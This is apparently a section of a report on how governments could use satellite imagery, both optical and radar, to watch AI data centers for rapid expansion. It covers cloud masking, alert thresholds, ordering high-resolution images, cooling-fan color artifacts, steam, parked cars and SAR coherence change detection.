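If a patch of ground is expected to reflect 18% of sunlight in November, give or take 3 percentage points, and fresh concrete there reflects 36%, the score is 6. That is far outside normal variation, especially if hundreds of neighboring pixels change together.

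Before this comparison, the software has to mask clouds and their shadows, because a cloud is as bright as new concrete and its shadow is as dark as new asphalt. Planet sells a version of PlanetScope that labels every pixel as clear, cloud, shadow, haze or other contamination such as snow. This version, which arrives after 48 hours, also evens out color differences between satellites and aligns the images to within a pixel, so that a shift between images doesn't make a roof's edge look like a change. If the software misses a thin cloud, it may raise a false alarm. It may also mistake a white plume or a shiny new roof for cloud and discard it.

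Setting the alert threshold means trading speed against false alarms. If a government watches 50 sites, gets 96 usable images of each per year, and sets the threshold so that an unchanged site has a 1% chance of triggering an alert in each image, it will get about 48 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week. Waiting for two alerts in a row would cut that to about one every two years if the errors were independent, but would delay detection by roughly four days. Real errors aren't independent, since snow can lie for weeks, but waiting still helps. According to *AnomalyCD* (2024), the algorithm that USGS adopted for tracking land cover counts a change as real only when it persists through several consecutive images. That approach is better suited to mapping forests and cities than to detecting a dash quickly.

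### How well this has worked elsewhere

The livestock farms are a useful comparison because the researchers already knew where the farms were. Chugg and colleagues trained software to estimate how likely each pixel was to belong to a barn. They then tested two explanations of each farm's image series, that the buildings stayed the same or that they grew at some date. The better the second explanation fit relative to the first, the stronger the sign of expansion.

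The method's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would score a randomly chosen farm that had expanded above one that hadn't 86% of the time. That is good, but only 22 farms had clearly expanded, against 1,414 that clearly hadn't. With this AUC, a balanced threshold might catch 78% of the expansions and wrongly flag 22% of the other farms, which would produce about 17 correct alerts and more than 300 false alarms. A government watching a few dozen data centers could check every alert, but it would have to treat each one only as a reason to look again. New barns on farmland are also probably easier to spot than new equipment at a site already full of it.

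In a test closer to espionage, *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) analyzed Sentinel-2 images from December 2019 to July 2024 of Natanz, the nuclear site where Iran was building an underground centrifuge plant. After removing the cloudiest images, the researchers had 335 left, about one every five days, partly because the climate is dry. They adjusted each image for overall brightness and contrast, which reduced seasonal effects and removed a jump in January 2022, when the way Sentinel-2 recorded its data changed.

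The eight most significant changes included a dirt road, the foundation of a likely concrete plant, and a new access highway. Sharper reference images supported seven of the eight but were inconclusive about the last, possibly a small structure. Three other algorithms found between four and seven of the same changes in the same images, so the choice of software matters a good deal. The check against sharper images wasn't fully independent, because the software had also been trained on high-resolution images to recognize construction at Natanz. The software also had a complete record to work with, including images from long after each change. During a dash, it would have only the few images taken since the change began.

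### From an alert to a closer look

An alert is most useful as a reason to order a sharper image of part of the site. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes a system that takes this two-step approach, built for a competition run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. The system first searches wide areas for possible construction, then examines each candidate at 2-meter resolution to refine the dates and identify the phase of work. It drops the candidate if the second step finds neither site preparation nor active construction. The wide search averages each sensor's images over a whole year, which would be too slow to catch rapid construction, but someone monitoring a known site can skip that step.

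Satellite operators can follow up quickly with a sharper camera. The Indian images taken 27 minutes apart showed a landslide that set off a deadly flood and destroyed a power station. Scientists analyzed them within hours, and Planet pointed its high-resolution SkySat satellites at the valley. But people already knew where to look from news of the disaster. At a data center, the first hint might be a few dozen pixels that are slightly too bright, and someone would have to decide whether they justify ordering a high-resolution image.

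## Ordering high-resolution images

If the analyst wants a closer look at the bright pixels, the next step is to order a high-resolution image. The United States and China can use their own high-resolution satellites, while most other governments and nearly all researchers buy from a few companies. The order goes through much the same steps either way.

### From an order to an image

A customer starts an order by choosing a place and a time window. The place is easy to choose when the site is known. According to the *Gen-3* data sheet, the newest satellites of the American company BlackSky photograph at least 3.7 by 4.9 kilometers at a time. The Abilene campus covers about 3 square kilometers, so it would easily fit in one image. The time window takes more thought, because an order for tomorrow morning depends on one or two passes, while an order for any time in the next two weeks can use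 any pass with clear skies.

The customer also limits how far the satellite may tilt away from straight down. A satellite 500 kilometers up can photograph places about 290 kilometers to either side of its track if it tilts by up to 30 degrees, and about 520 kilometers if it tilts by up to 45 degrees. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Beijing and Omaha, one sun-synchronous satellite would get a chance to photograph a given site in daylight about every three days with the 30-degree limit and every two days with the 45-degree limit.

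A slanted view shows less detail, because the camera is farther from the site and sees the ground at an angle. A pixel that covers 50 by 50 centimeters when the camera points straight down covers about 58 by 69 centimeters when it tilts 30 degrees from vertical, and 74 by 114 at 45 degrees. Buildings also seem to lean, so a tall hall may hide the chillers behind it. Almost any angle is good enough to check whether 50 chillers have arrived, but it is probably worth waiting a day for a better one to count fans.

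Planet Labs' *Redefining High-Resolution Tasking With Pelican and Tasking Credits* describes two kinds of order with different priorities, both paid for from a pool of credits. Assured tasking is for images needed at a particular time or within a very narrow window. Flexible tasking is for images needed within a general timeframe, and it uses fewer credits. Customers can also let Planet choose between its two high-resolution fleets, SkySat and Pelican, so that whichever can fill the order first takes the image.

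Assured tasking reserves the satellite, but clouds can still block the view. If each day has a 40% chance of a clear view, a single assured attempt fails 60% of the time. A flexible order that gets one attempt a day for five days would succeed 92% of the time if the days were independent. The actual rate would be somewhat lower because cloudy days come in runs. A government that needs an image quickly would do well to place a flexible order immediately and add an assured one as soon as a clear morning is forecast.

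Other customers may want the same satellite. A satellite crosses 600 kilometers of ground in about 85 seconds, and it has to turn and settle before photographing each new target. If several customers want images of places along that stretch, some will have to wait for another pass. Governments pay to avoid this wait. According to The Next Web's *Planet Labs is not selling satellite images* (2026), Germany signed a €240 million deal in 2025 that includes dedicated Pelican capacity over European regions. *BlackSky, Firefly and Momentus Lock In Their Next Missions* (Lambe, 2026) reports that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, expanded its BlackSky contract on December 1, 2026, to add a service that BlackSky calls Gen-3 assured access. An ordinary customer's order is likely to wait longest during an international crisis, which is also when a government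 would most want to check on a rival's data centers.

Once the operator has scheduled the order, it sends the commands to the satellite through a ground station. If the order arrives after the last upload before a pass, the satellite can fly directly over the site without photographing it.

The supplier then checks the image for cloud. Contracts often accept a small amount, perhaps 15% of the scene, so an accepted image can still have cloud over the new equipment. If cloud has spoiled the image, the satellite has to try again. A second satellite ten minutes later will mostly see the same cloud, so passes spread across the day are more useful than the same number close together. The customer can also switch to radar after one or two failures. Delivering a good image to the customer usually takes from about an hour to a day.

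### The commercial fleets, now and planned

Five satellite fleets account for most of the high-resolution images a government could buy from American and European companies. Vantor (called Maxar Intelligence until 2025) operates WorldView Legion, and the European company Airbus operates Pléiades Neo.

| | Pixel size | In orbit | Daylight passes per day | Order to collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
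| WorldView Legion | about 30 cm | 6 | up to 15, counting Vantor's older satellites | depends on the contract and the next pass |
| Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | 2 | about 1 | 30–40 minutes at best, if a pass is due |
| SkySat | 50 cm | what remains of 21 | several, fewer as satellites retire | depends on the window ordered |
| Pelican | 50 cm | 8 in May 2026, plus a demonstrator | about 2–4 | depends on the window ordered |
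| BlackSky Gen-3 | 35 cm | 4 in March 2026 | about 1–2 | under 10 hours |

The collection times and Vantor's 15 passes are the suppliers' own claims. The figures for Pelican and Gen-3 passes are estimates from orbital geometry for a site at 40 degrees north. The lower number is for a tilt of up to 30 degrees, and the higher is for up to 45. The Pelican estimate also assumes that all eight satellites are in sun-synchronous orbits.

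Suppliers often quote the performance of fleets they haven't finished launching. Planet plans a fleet of 32 Pelicans, which The Next Web says could photograph any place up to 10 times a day, or up to 30 times at middle latitudes. The article counts nine in orbit after a launch on May 3, 2026, but that seems to include Pelican-1, which the World Meteorological Organization's *Pelican* record lists as a technology demonstrator. Planet Labs' *Planet Launches Three Additional High Resolution Pelican Satellites* (2026) reports five launched in 2025 and three in May 2026, for a total of eight. One of the eight belongs to Sweden, according to SatNow's *Planet Lab's Pelican First-light Images Features Sweden’s Sovereign Satellite Imagery* (2026), so other customers can't rely on it.

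The fleet has probably grown since. XOL Africa's *US satellite company Planet Labs captures Angola’s capital* (2026) reported on November 4 that Planet had released the first images of Luanda from its latest high-resolution satellite. Planet also wants to move to 30-centimeter pixels. Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) announced in September that a new factory would finish its first 30-centimeter Pelican by the end of the year and could eventually build up to 60 satellites a year. Euronews' *Planet Labs opens Berlin satellite factory* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for the first launch of a satellite built there.

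The satellites already in orbit may capture slightly sharper images than the products Planet Labs sells from them. Planet's *Planet Launches High Resolution Pelican 5 Pelican 6 Satellites and 36 SuperDoves* describes Pelican 5 and Pelican 6 as designed for 40-centimeter images, which Planet sells as 50-centimeter products. One of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans would span 11 pixels in the product, compared with 18 in an image from Vantor or Airbus. Eleven pixels is enough to see a fan, but counting densely packed smaller ones would be harder.

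BlackSky is behind schedule in deploying its Gen-3 satellites. It launched the fourth on March 5, 2026, and announced a week later that the satellite was ready and the service open to all customers (BlackSky, 2026). The news outlet Payload had reported that the company hoped to have a dozen in orbit by the end of 2026, but *BlackSky Trims Gen-3 2026 Deployment Plan* (Wall, 2026) reports that it lowered the goal to eight or nine after finding problems while testing earlier spacecraft. Eight would give about three to five chances a day to image a site at 40 degrees north in daylight. BlackSky (2026) also says that Gen-3s will join a fifty-satellite constellation that an international consortium is planning.

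The data sheet lists a time of under 10 hours from order to collection, with a footnote that timelines vary by customer. With only four satellites, an order placed on a winter evening would often take longer, since the night alone lasts more than 10 hours. The sheet also mentions hourly revisits, which at 40 degrees north would take about 20 satellites that tilt up to 45 degrees, and half the passes would be in the dark. BlackSky's *Gen-3* web page advertises delivery within 60 minutes of collection, with a footnote that this assumes 16 satellites in orbit.

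BlackSky's orbits have an advantage for watching a data center because the satellites pass over it at changing times of day. WMO's *BlackSky-23 (Gen3-4)* lists the fourth Gen-3 satellite in a drifting orbit at 450 kilometers, tilted 59 degrees from the equator. At that tilt, the satellite passes a given place about 20 minutes earlier each day. Over a few weeks, it passes in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, so it could catch a truck that always arrives after the Doves have passed. But each satellite also spends weeks passing the site mainly at night.

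Some Gen-3 night passes are still useful. BlackSky (2025) offers night images, which could show a construction yard lit at two in the morning. The satellites also have a shortwave infrared camera with 1.2-meter pixels. According to the data sheet, it improves images in haze, smoke and cloud. The claim about cloud is questionable, because shortwave infrared waves are at most a few micrometers long and cloud droplets are usually larger, so an ordinary cloud still blocks the view.

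The additional passes that both companies plan would help a great deal at a site with broken cloud, where an extra afternoon pass might coincide with a gap, but much less under a solid winter overcast that lasts ten days.

### Why a spinning fan turns red and blue

High-resolution images show a few signs that a building is in operation. The most unusual is a colored pattern on cooling fans, caused by how satellites record color.

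Many satellites use a pushbroom sensor, which scans the ground with long rows of detectors as the satellite moves forward. Aati, Martos and colleagues (2026) note in *Operational Band-to-Band Correction and Attitude Refinement of Pelican-2* that Pelican changed to this design from SkySat's. The red, green and blue detectors sit in separate rows, so each point on the ground passes under one color after another. Software then shifts the three images until they line up. This works well for roofs and roads but not for moving objects, so cars leave colored streaks in the Doves' images.

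A spinning fan can leave red and blue pixels in a satellite image because the satellite records the two colors a tenth of a second apart. For example, a pale fan blade might reflect 40% of sunlight and the dark opening below it 5%. If the blade covers a pixel when the satellite records red but has moved on when it records blue, that pixel has a red value of 40 and a blue value of 5, so it looks red. The pixel that the blade has just reached has the opposite values and looks blue. If the fan is still, the color values match and the blades look gray.

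A tenth of a second is long enough for this to show. In that time, the blade tips of a 5.5-meter fan turning once a second move 1.7 meters, more than three pixels at 50-centimeter resolution. On many satellites the color bands are coarser than the black-and-white band that supplies the fine detail, so the fan usually appears as a smudge of colors rather than separate red and blue blades.

Epoch AI relies on these colored smudges in several places. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia. Staff judged on August 18, 2026 that Building 5 there was operating, because it looked complete and some of its cooling-tower fans had the smudges. The evidence was stronger at Meta Eagle Mountain, where it also included parked cars.

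The artifacts are much less useful for determining how heavily a building is being used. In principle, the angle between a blade's red and blue images, divided by the time between the two recordings, gives the fan's speed. But the blades all look alike, so different speeds can produce the same pattern. If a fan has eight blades, spaced 45 degrees apart, and the recordings are a tenth of a second apart, then at 75 turns a minute each blade moves exactly 45 degrees and lands where the next one was. The colors match, and the fan seems to be standing still. The same happens at 150 turns a minute. Speeds of 60 and 135 turns a minute also produce identical patterns, because the blades move 36 degrees at the first speed and 81 at the second, a difference of exactly 45.

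Analysts could rule out some of these possibilities with a satellite that records several color bands at slightly different times. Knowing the exact timing and the number of blades would help, as would a sharper image of the fan than most satellites provide. For now, the Federation of American Scientists seems right that analysts can't read a cooling tower's fan speed from such images.

Counting the fans that are turning is more practical, but the count depends on how the operator controls them. Airflow is roughly proportional to fan speed, while power use grows with the cube of speed. Ten fans at half speed therefore move as much air as five at full speed, for about a quarter of the electricity. This gives an operator with variable-speed fans good reason to keep most of them turning slowly all the time. When the load rises from 65% to 90%, the fans speed up, but the number turning may not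 change.

At a site with fixed-speed fans, the operator would have to switch on more of them to cool a heavier load, and an analyst might notice the number running rise from, say, 60 to 85. Hot weather can also raise the number, but the analyst could partly correct for this by comparing the building with its neighbors in the same image, since they are all in the same weather. An increase at one building is better evidence of a heavier load than an increase across the whole campus on a warm day.

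A turning fan doesn't prove that chips are running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes colored artifacts on a small number of fans on Building 1 but lists zero megawatts of computing. Workers were still finishing the site next door. A likely explanation is testing, because builders run cooling equipment before they rely on it to cool expensive chips.

A building's heat also doesn't show how much computing it does. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 megawatts of computing equipment with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, while Meta's Eagle Mountain site has only 133 megawatts but the equivalent of 151,000 H100s. By these estimates, Eagle Mountain has about 2.4 times as much computing power per megawatt.

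### Steam and parked cars

Steam is better evidence of heat than a turning fan, because a fan can turn in a tower with nothing to cool. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam as clear evidence that both of the site's buildings were operating. A plume appears only when a tower's warm, moist air meets outside air cool or humid enough for the water to condense into droplets. On a hot, dry afternoon, the same tower at the same load might show no plume. Missing steam is therefore only weak evidence that a building is idle, and it is no evidence at a site with dry cooling.

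A plume's size is also a poor measure of load, since wind can disperse it and cold air can make it much larger. Comparing towers in one image avoids some of this problem, because weather can't explain why one group is steaming and an identical group beside it isn't. Even then, the heat may not come from chips. Before a new hall opens, builders often test its cooling with load banks, which are essentially large electric heaters.

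Cars are easier to count than fans, and BlackSky says its software can automatically tell cars from vans, trucks, buses and construction vehicles. Someone watching 50 sites could use it to count the vehicles in every parking lot in every image. This would help distinguish a site full of construction crews from one with only operating staff. But an ordinary number of cars doesn't rule out a dash, which may not need extra staff on site.

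All three signs are most useful when a building first opens. A hall that was dark in September and has turning fans, steam and parked cars in October has very probably started up. If the developer filled it with chips ahead of schedule, that could be part of a dash. The signs are less useful at a hall that has been busy for two years, because its fans were already turning before the dash began.

### Government satellites

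The United States and China can see at least as much as commercial images show. Both have more capable satellites of their own, though they keep most of the details secret.

The sharpest known American images come from a small number of large satellites. In 2019 President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and independent analysts estimated that it showed details about 10 centimeters across. Their estimate fits the common belief that these satellites have mirrors about 2.4 meters wide, like the Hubble telescope's, since a mirror that size could in theory resolve about 10 centimeters in green light from 400 kilometers up. An analyst with images this sharp could probably see the individual blades of a stopped fan.

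A few large satellites can't look everywhere often, so since May 2024 the NRO has been launching a constellation of many smaller ones. Reuters reported that SpaceX was building it. By late 2025 the agency had put about 200 in orbit, and it planned further launches through 2029. The agency says the constellation will revisit targets more often and deliver data faster, but it doesn't say how many of the satellites carry cameras or how sharp the cameras are. If half of the satellites had cameras and could tilt 30 degrees, they would have around 30 chances a day to photograph a site at 40 degrees north in daylight.

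China's nearest public counterpart is Jilin-1, a fleet of more than 100 satellites owned by the state-backed company Chang Guang Satellite Technology. Many of them take images with pixels between 50 centimeters and one meter. The company has claimed that the fleet can revisit any place on Earth 35 to 40 times a day. That figure is a little high but not unreasonable, since 100 ordinary sun-synchronous satellites would give about 30 daylight chances a day at 40 degrees north with the 30-degree limit, and more with more oblique views. The Chinese military also has its own imaging satellites, most of them under the name Yaogan.

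At such rates, both governments can photograph a rival's best-known data centers on almost any clear day, usually several times. More satellites would do little to shorten the wait, except where the sky clears only briefly. Analysts' attention may run out first, because a fleet that can take 30 images a day of one site can't do so for every military base, port and data center on the list.

China also has cameras in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometers above the equator. A satellite there orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over the same spot and can watch a region continuously. It could photograph a site every few minutes, including through the first gap in the clouds. Gaofen-4, launched in 2015, has 50-meter pixels in daylight. Later satellites take sharper images, and some outside analysts believe that Yaogan-41, launched in December 2023, can pick out objects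 the size of a car.

That would be impressive, since separating details 4.5 meters apart from geostationary height takes a mirror nearly 5 meters wide, twice the width of Hubble's. A smaller telescope might detect a bright car on dark ground, but only as a single pixel. Even if the estimate is right, the images would be no sharper than PlanetScope's. The larger problem for China is that these satellites sit over Asia and the western Pacific. They can watch Japan, Taiwan and ships at sea, but the Earth's curve hides the mainland United States, including the data center in Abilene.

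### When a customer can't get the images

A government without its own satellites depends on suppliers and on the countries that license them. It can usually get the images it needs. Private researchers assessed a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, and one of Planet's new Pelican satellites photographed the Chinese city of Taiyuan two days after its launch in May. But access can fail with very little notice.

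In March 2025, when the Trump administration paused its support for Ukraine, it also suspended the country's access to Maxar's images through an American government program. Access returned within about a week, after talks between the two governments, and Ukraine could still turn to other suppliers in the meantime. But a week's interruption would take up a sixth of a six-week dash, and arranging a new contract, software and delivery may take longer than a week.

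A supplier can also hold back images from nearly everyone for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, during the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby areas by four days, and soon extended the delay to two weeks. In April, at the American government's request, it stopped routinely releasing images of the conflict region and began deciding case by case. The Ajman data center is in the Gulf region, so anyone who relied on Planet to watch it could have lost much of their coverage.

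American companies need a federal license to operate imaging satellites, and the license can let the government restrict what they collect or sell when national security is at stake. Since 1996 a separate law has barred American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than what foreign companies offer. In 2020 regulators changed the resolution limit from 2 meters to 40 centimeters because foreign images had improved. The government could try a similar restriction on images of American AI data centers, but it would inconvenience journalists and researchers far more than China, which doesn't need to buy the images.

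The government can also keep images from other customers by buying exclusive rights to them. In 2001, during the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This would cost more today because there are more suppliers, but long contracts for priority access also limit other customers' access, though less severely.

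Governments have responded by buying satellites as well as images. Sweden's Pelican reached orbit in May 2026, months after Planet announced the agreement. Planet presents its Berlin factory as a way for Germany and Europe to gain capacity under their own control. How much control they would gain is debatable because the designer is an American company, a question Euronews also raised. A cheaper precaution is to hold contracts with companies in more than one country, such as Airbus and Vantor, so that one government's decision can't stop every order.

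Chinese companies are another possible source, but buying from them carries risks. In April 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang of supplying images that helped the Houthis in Yemen target American ships, which the company denied. A customer cut off by American suppliers might therefore still find a seller, but it could face sanctions for buying, and a state watching China's data centers could hardly rely on a Chinese company to photograph them. The supplier also learns from every order which site the customer is worried about, and perhaps when the worry began.

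## Using radar at night and through cloud

Winter cloud can prevent satellites from taking sharp photographs for a week or more. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can still produce an image on almost every pass, but the most sensitive way of comparing these images works only if the satellite returns to nearly the same position.

### How radar builds an image

A radar satellite looks to one side of its track and sends out thousands of pulses a second. Echoes from nearby ground return before echoes from farther away, so their timing gives a position across the track. How close two objects can be and still appear separate depends on the bandwidth, which is the range of frequencies in each pulse:

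*separation across the track = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth × sine of the angle from vertical)*

A pulse with a bandwidth of 1.2 gigahertz that reaches the ground 30 degrees from vertical can separate objects 25 centimeters apart.

Timing doesn't give a position along the track, because echoes from a point just ahead of the satellite and a point equally far behind it arrive together. But the satellite's motion raises the frequency of echoes from ahead and lowers the frequency of echoes from behind. A computer follows this Doppler shift over many pulses to work out where each echo came from. The longer the stretch of orbit it uses, the finer the detail:

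*separation along the track = wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × length of orbit used)*

Commercial radar satellites mostly use a wavelength of about 3.1 centimeters. At that wavelength, a satellite 600 kilometers from its target must collect data along 37 kilometers of its orbit to resolve 25-centimeter detail, which takes about five seconds.

The method assumes that nothing on the ground moves during those seconds. *Motion Estimation and Imaging of Complex Scenes with Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2012) explains that motion degrades the image. A truck approaching the radar at 5 meters per second adds its own Doppler shift, so it appears about 400 meters from the road it is driving on.

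The strength of an echo depends on the viewing angle as well as the surface, according to *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021). Smooth asphalt looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, while gravel scatters some of it back. Metal corners look bright because three surfaces that meet at right angles send the pulse straight back to the satellite. An ideal corner with half-meter edges returns more than 2,000 times as much energy as a square meter of grass. Radar doesn't show temperature, so a chiller running at full power looks the same as one that is switched off, unless its moving parts affect the echo.

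### Public and commercial fleets

The main free source of radar images is Europe's Sentinel-1. Its two working satellites, 1C and 1D, each repeat their track every 12 days, so the pair covers it every 6, according to Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) in *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*. But Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission* says that even with two satellites, most land gets an image only every 12 days, while Europe and some areas of special interest get one every 6. The satellites follow a fixed plan, so a government can't order an extra image of a particular data center.

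Three companies sell much sharper images to order: ICEYE, which is based in Finland, and Capella Space and Umbra in the United States.

| | Resolution | Revisit interval | From order to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | 5 × 20 m | 12 days for most land, 6 days in Europe | no orders; data within 6 hours of collection |
| ICEYE | 25 cm to 15 m | 20 hours on average at the equator, probably with an older, smaller fleet | about 15 hours with the fastest standard terms |
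| Capella | 25 cm at best | 2–15 passes a day | 3–8 hours |
| Umbra | 25 cm to 2 m | about 4 passes a day | under 3 hours at best |

Most of the figures for Capella and ICEYE are the companies' own claims. According to ICEYE's *Tasking*, the company asks for 12 hours' notice before collection and offers delivery within 3 or 8 hours afterward, a target it says it meets more than 90% of the time. A cheaper order needs 24 hours' notice, and ICEYE doesn't promise to take the image. Unless the customer pays extra for secrecy, other customers can find the image in ICEYE's catalog 14 days later, so a rival might learn that someone is watching.

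ICEYE (2026) says it has launched 76 satellites and that the newest can show details as small as 16 centimeters. The total includes satellites built for particular governments, so an ordinary customer can't use them all. The company also says its latest generation makes revisits of under 15 minutes "more accessible", which is too vague to plan around. ESA notes that the satellites pass at different times of day, which is more useful for watching a data center. BlackSky's satellites also pass at different times, but radar works as well at night as during the day.

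Capella Space's *Solving SAR's Largest Bottleneck* (2026) reports that after taking an image, a satellite has typically needed 20 to 60 minutes to come within range of a ground station, and that processing begins only after that. Capella is testing a laser link that would pass the data through other satellites instead. Saving an hour could matter a great deal to someone tracking a convoy, but it would barely affect the warning of a six-week dash.

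The best independent evidence comes from a NASA evaluation in which 13 research teams used Umbra's five satellites for about a year. *Umbra SAR Principal Investigator Evaluation Summary* (Bell, Nickeson and Policelli, 2026) reports that one team received images of several wildfires less than three hours after ordering them. That was a best result, not an average. The figure of four passes a day comes from a reseller, SpaceAye, and seems plausible. By the orbital geometry used earlier for cameras, five satellites that can tilt 45 degrees would get about five chances a day to image a site at 40 degrees north, counting night passes. Radar loses some of these because it can't image the strip directly below the satellite.

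### Comparing brightness

The simpler way to find a change is to compare the brightness of each spot on two dates. The main difficulty is speckle, a grainy pattern that covers even a uniform field. Each pixel combines echoes from many small objects, such as stones or blades of grass. These echoes happen to reinforce each other in some pixels and cancel out in others.

Software reduces speckle by averaging several independent views of the same ground, called looks:

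*scatter ÷ average brightness = 1 ÷ √(number of looks)*

With one look, the scatter in brightness is as large as the average brightness. With 16 looks it falls to a quarter of the average, but the extra looks usually require either less detail or a longer recording. A metal chiller could easily be ten times as bright as the grass it replaced, so it would stand out after modest averaging, but a new heap of gravel on a gravel yard might not.

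Too much smoothing can also hide real changes. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) warns that the filter used to clean up its images can weaken the signal from isolated industrial objects. At a data center, a single new generator could disappear from the image.

### Comparing phase

Coherent change detection is much more sensitive. The radar records each echo's strength and also its phase, which is its position in the wave's cycle. The phase depends on the distance to the ground and back, so a stone that moves 8 millimeters toward the satellite shifts its echo by about half a cycle.

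Software compares a small patch of pixels in two images and calculates its coherence:

*coherence = |Σ(s₁ × s₂\*)| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are a pixel's values on the two dates, each containing strength and phase, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase. The result is close to 1 if the patch hasn't changed and close to 0 if its echoes no longer match. If the stones in a gravel yard shift at random by about 2 millimeters along the line of sight, coherence falls to about 0.72. With shifts of 5 millimeters it falls to about 0.13, although the yard may look as bright as before. A truck that drives across loose ground can therefore leave a track that is visible in the coherence image long after the truck has gone.

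But a change in the satellite's position has a similar effect. A new angle changes the distances to the stones by different amounts, so their echoes combine differently even if nobody has touched the ground. For flat ground, a 3.1-centimeter wavelength, 50-centimeter detail and a distance of 700 kilometers, coherence disappears completely when the two positions are about 26 kilometers apart, measured across the line of sight. Two ordinary passes can easily be hundreds of kilometers apart.

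Capella Space's *Constellation Reliability* (2026) says the company's satellites can stay within 500 meters of a planned path, which is more than close enough by this calculation. One satellite took 18 matching images of Mexico City at three-day intervals, and they were consistent enough to measure the rate at which the ground was sinking to within about a centimeter a year. So the technique can work in a built-up area for more than six weeks.

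Because the images must be taken from matching positions, the useful revisit interval is much longer than the advertised one. Capella may pass a site several times a day, but a matching pass comes only every three days, so the average wait to detect a change would be a day and a half. NASA's *CSDA Vendor* page lists some ICEYE satellites as repeating the same track daily, but ESA gives a range of 1 to 22 days across the fleet. With Sentinel-1, the average wait is six days for most land. Umbra offered no product based on matching passes during NASA's evaluation, and several teams found it hard even to order a series of images from similar angles.

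The watcher also needs to know how coherent the site normally is. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020), a study of the Rohingya conflict in Myanmar, notes that finding a change takes two pairs of images. Three images are enough if the middle one belongs to both pairs, but at least two of them must come from before the change. A government that starts collecting only after it becomes suspicious may not have those two earlier images. Long gaps between images also make the comparison worse, because wind and rain have more time to disturb the ground.

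### What would show at a finished site

Radar is most useful for a dash that adds equipment outdoors. Fifty chillers on the 100-by-40-meter pad from the earlier example would cover about 40 of Sentinel-1's resolution cells, and the patch would probably brighten noticeably. A 50-centimeter radar image could show the rows, their shadows and perhaps the gaps between machines. Generators and shipping containers would also stand out, but an analyst may not be able to tell them apart because all of these are metal boxes. The analyst could use radar to date their arrival and then identify them with a camera on the first clear day.

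Phase comparison is better at showing the construction work that comes before the equipment. Excavation destroys coherence, and finished concrete restores it. The Rohingya study used this method to track the building of a transit camp, where concrete and metal structures replaced thatched houses and bare earth. The rise in coherence was enough to follow the work regardless of cloud.

Trucks are harder to detect. A parked truck might appear in one image and be gone from the next, but at a loading dock its echo mixes with the building's. Its tracks would show on gravel or dirt, but most finished data centers have paved roads, which tires don't disturb. A developer could deliver new racks through the main entrance and leave no trace unless a satellite happened to pass during unloading.

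Neither kind of comparison shows computing load directly.

### Vibrating machines and spinning fans

Radar may be able to detect load indirectly, because cooling equipment moves. ESA's *Listening to motion from space* describes a method that divides a few seconds of radar recording into short overlapping windows and tracks the phase of an object's radar echo from one window to the next. If the object vibrates, the phase swings back and forth at the same rate. The first experiment used an idling van parked in Glasgow.

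*Assessment of Spaceborne SAR Micro Motion Measurement for Vibration Based SHM* explores using vibration measurements from a single satellite pass to monitor the condition of structures. In *Vibrational Monitoring of Isolated Targets Using Single-Pass SAR Images*, Suppi, Lotti and colleagues (2025) detected vibration speeds as low as 10 millimeters per second in tests in Trento and Glasgow. The casing of a healthy industrial machine usually vibrates more slowly than that, at no more than a few millimeters per second. The test targets also stood alone, while a chiller may have 200 others around it.

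Machines indoors are even harder to observe with radar. *Exploiting synthetic aperture radar imagery for retrieving vibration signatures of concealed machinery* (2016) tested an aircraft's radar on three vibrating targets, one of them concealed. According to the paper, a building usually alters a machine's vibration and weakens the signal at the building's surface.

Spinning parts move much faster. ESA's *Innovative micro-Doppler processing and applications from SAR* reports that researchers used Capella's data to measure the size and rotation rate of a radar antenna on an oil tanker. In a blog post, ICEYE argues from the trace of turning rotors that two helicopters were about to take off.

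If this worked on a cooling fan, it could reveal the fan's speed, which analysts can't get from photographs. That looks difficult, though, because the fan's echo would overlap with the echoes of all the other fans. The blade tips of a 5.5-meter fan turning once a second move at 17 meters per second. At a viewing angle of 30 degrees from vertical, their Doppler shift would spread the echo up to about 700 meters in each direction along the satellite's track. Many blades are also made of fiberglass, which reflects less than metal.

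There seems to be no published test of either method on a data center's cooling equipment. A cooperative operator and a radar company could run one fairly cheaply. For now, a government shouldn't count on either method, and even a perfect reading of fan speed would need correcting for the weather.

### Errors that radar adds

Tall buildings cause a distortion called layover. The top of a wall is closer to the satellite than its base, so its echo arrives earlier and the radar places it too close to the satellite. With a viewing angle of 35 degrees from vertical, a 15-meter hall covers about 21 meters of the ground in front of it in the image and casts a 10-meter radar shadow behind. Chillers often stand in these areas. An image from the opposite side can show them, but it needs its own baseline image for comparison.

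Metal already at the site can also make new equipment harder to detect. Very bright objects produce streaks that can hide fainter objects nearby, and an echo that bounces between two machines arrives late, so it appears farther away than either of them. A new generator that would be easy to find in an empty field may only change the existing pattern of streaks and echoes in a crowded equipment yard.

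Rain can double the brightness of bare soil and reduce coherence. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing the site with similar ground nearby, since rain would affect both and construction only the site. Puddles and uneven drainage make the correction less reliable.

Images also have to line up. NASA's teams found that Umbra's were off by a few meters to hundreds of meters, and Bell and colleagues say this made changes hard to detect in cities and along coasts. At a data center, software could align the images on fixed features, such as the corners of the halls, so that misaligned bright edges don't look like changes.

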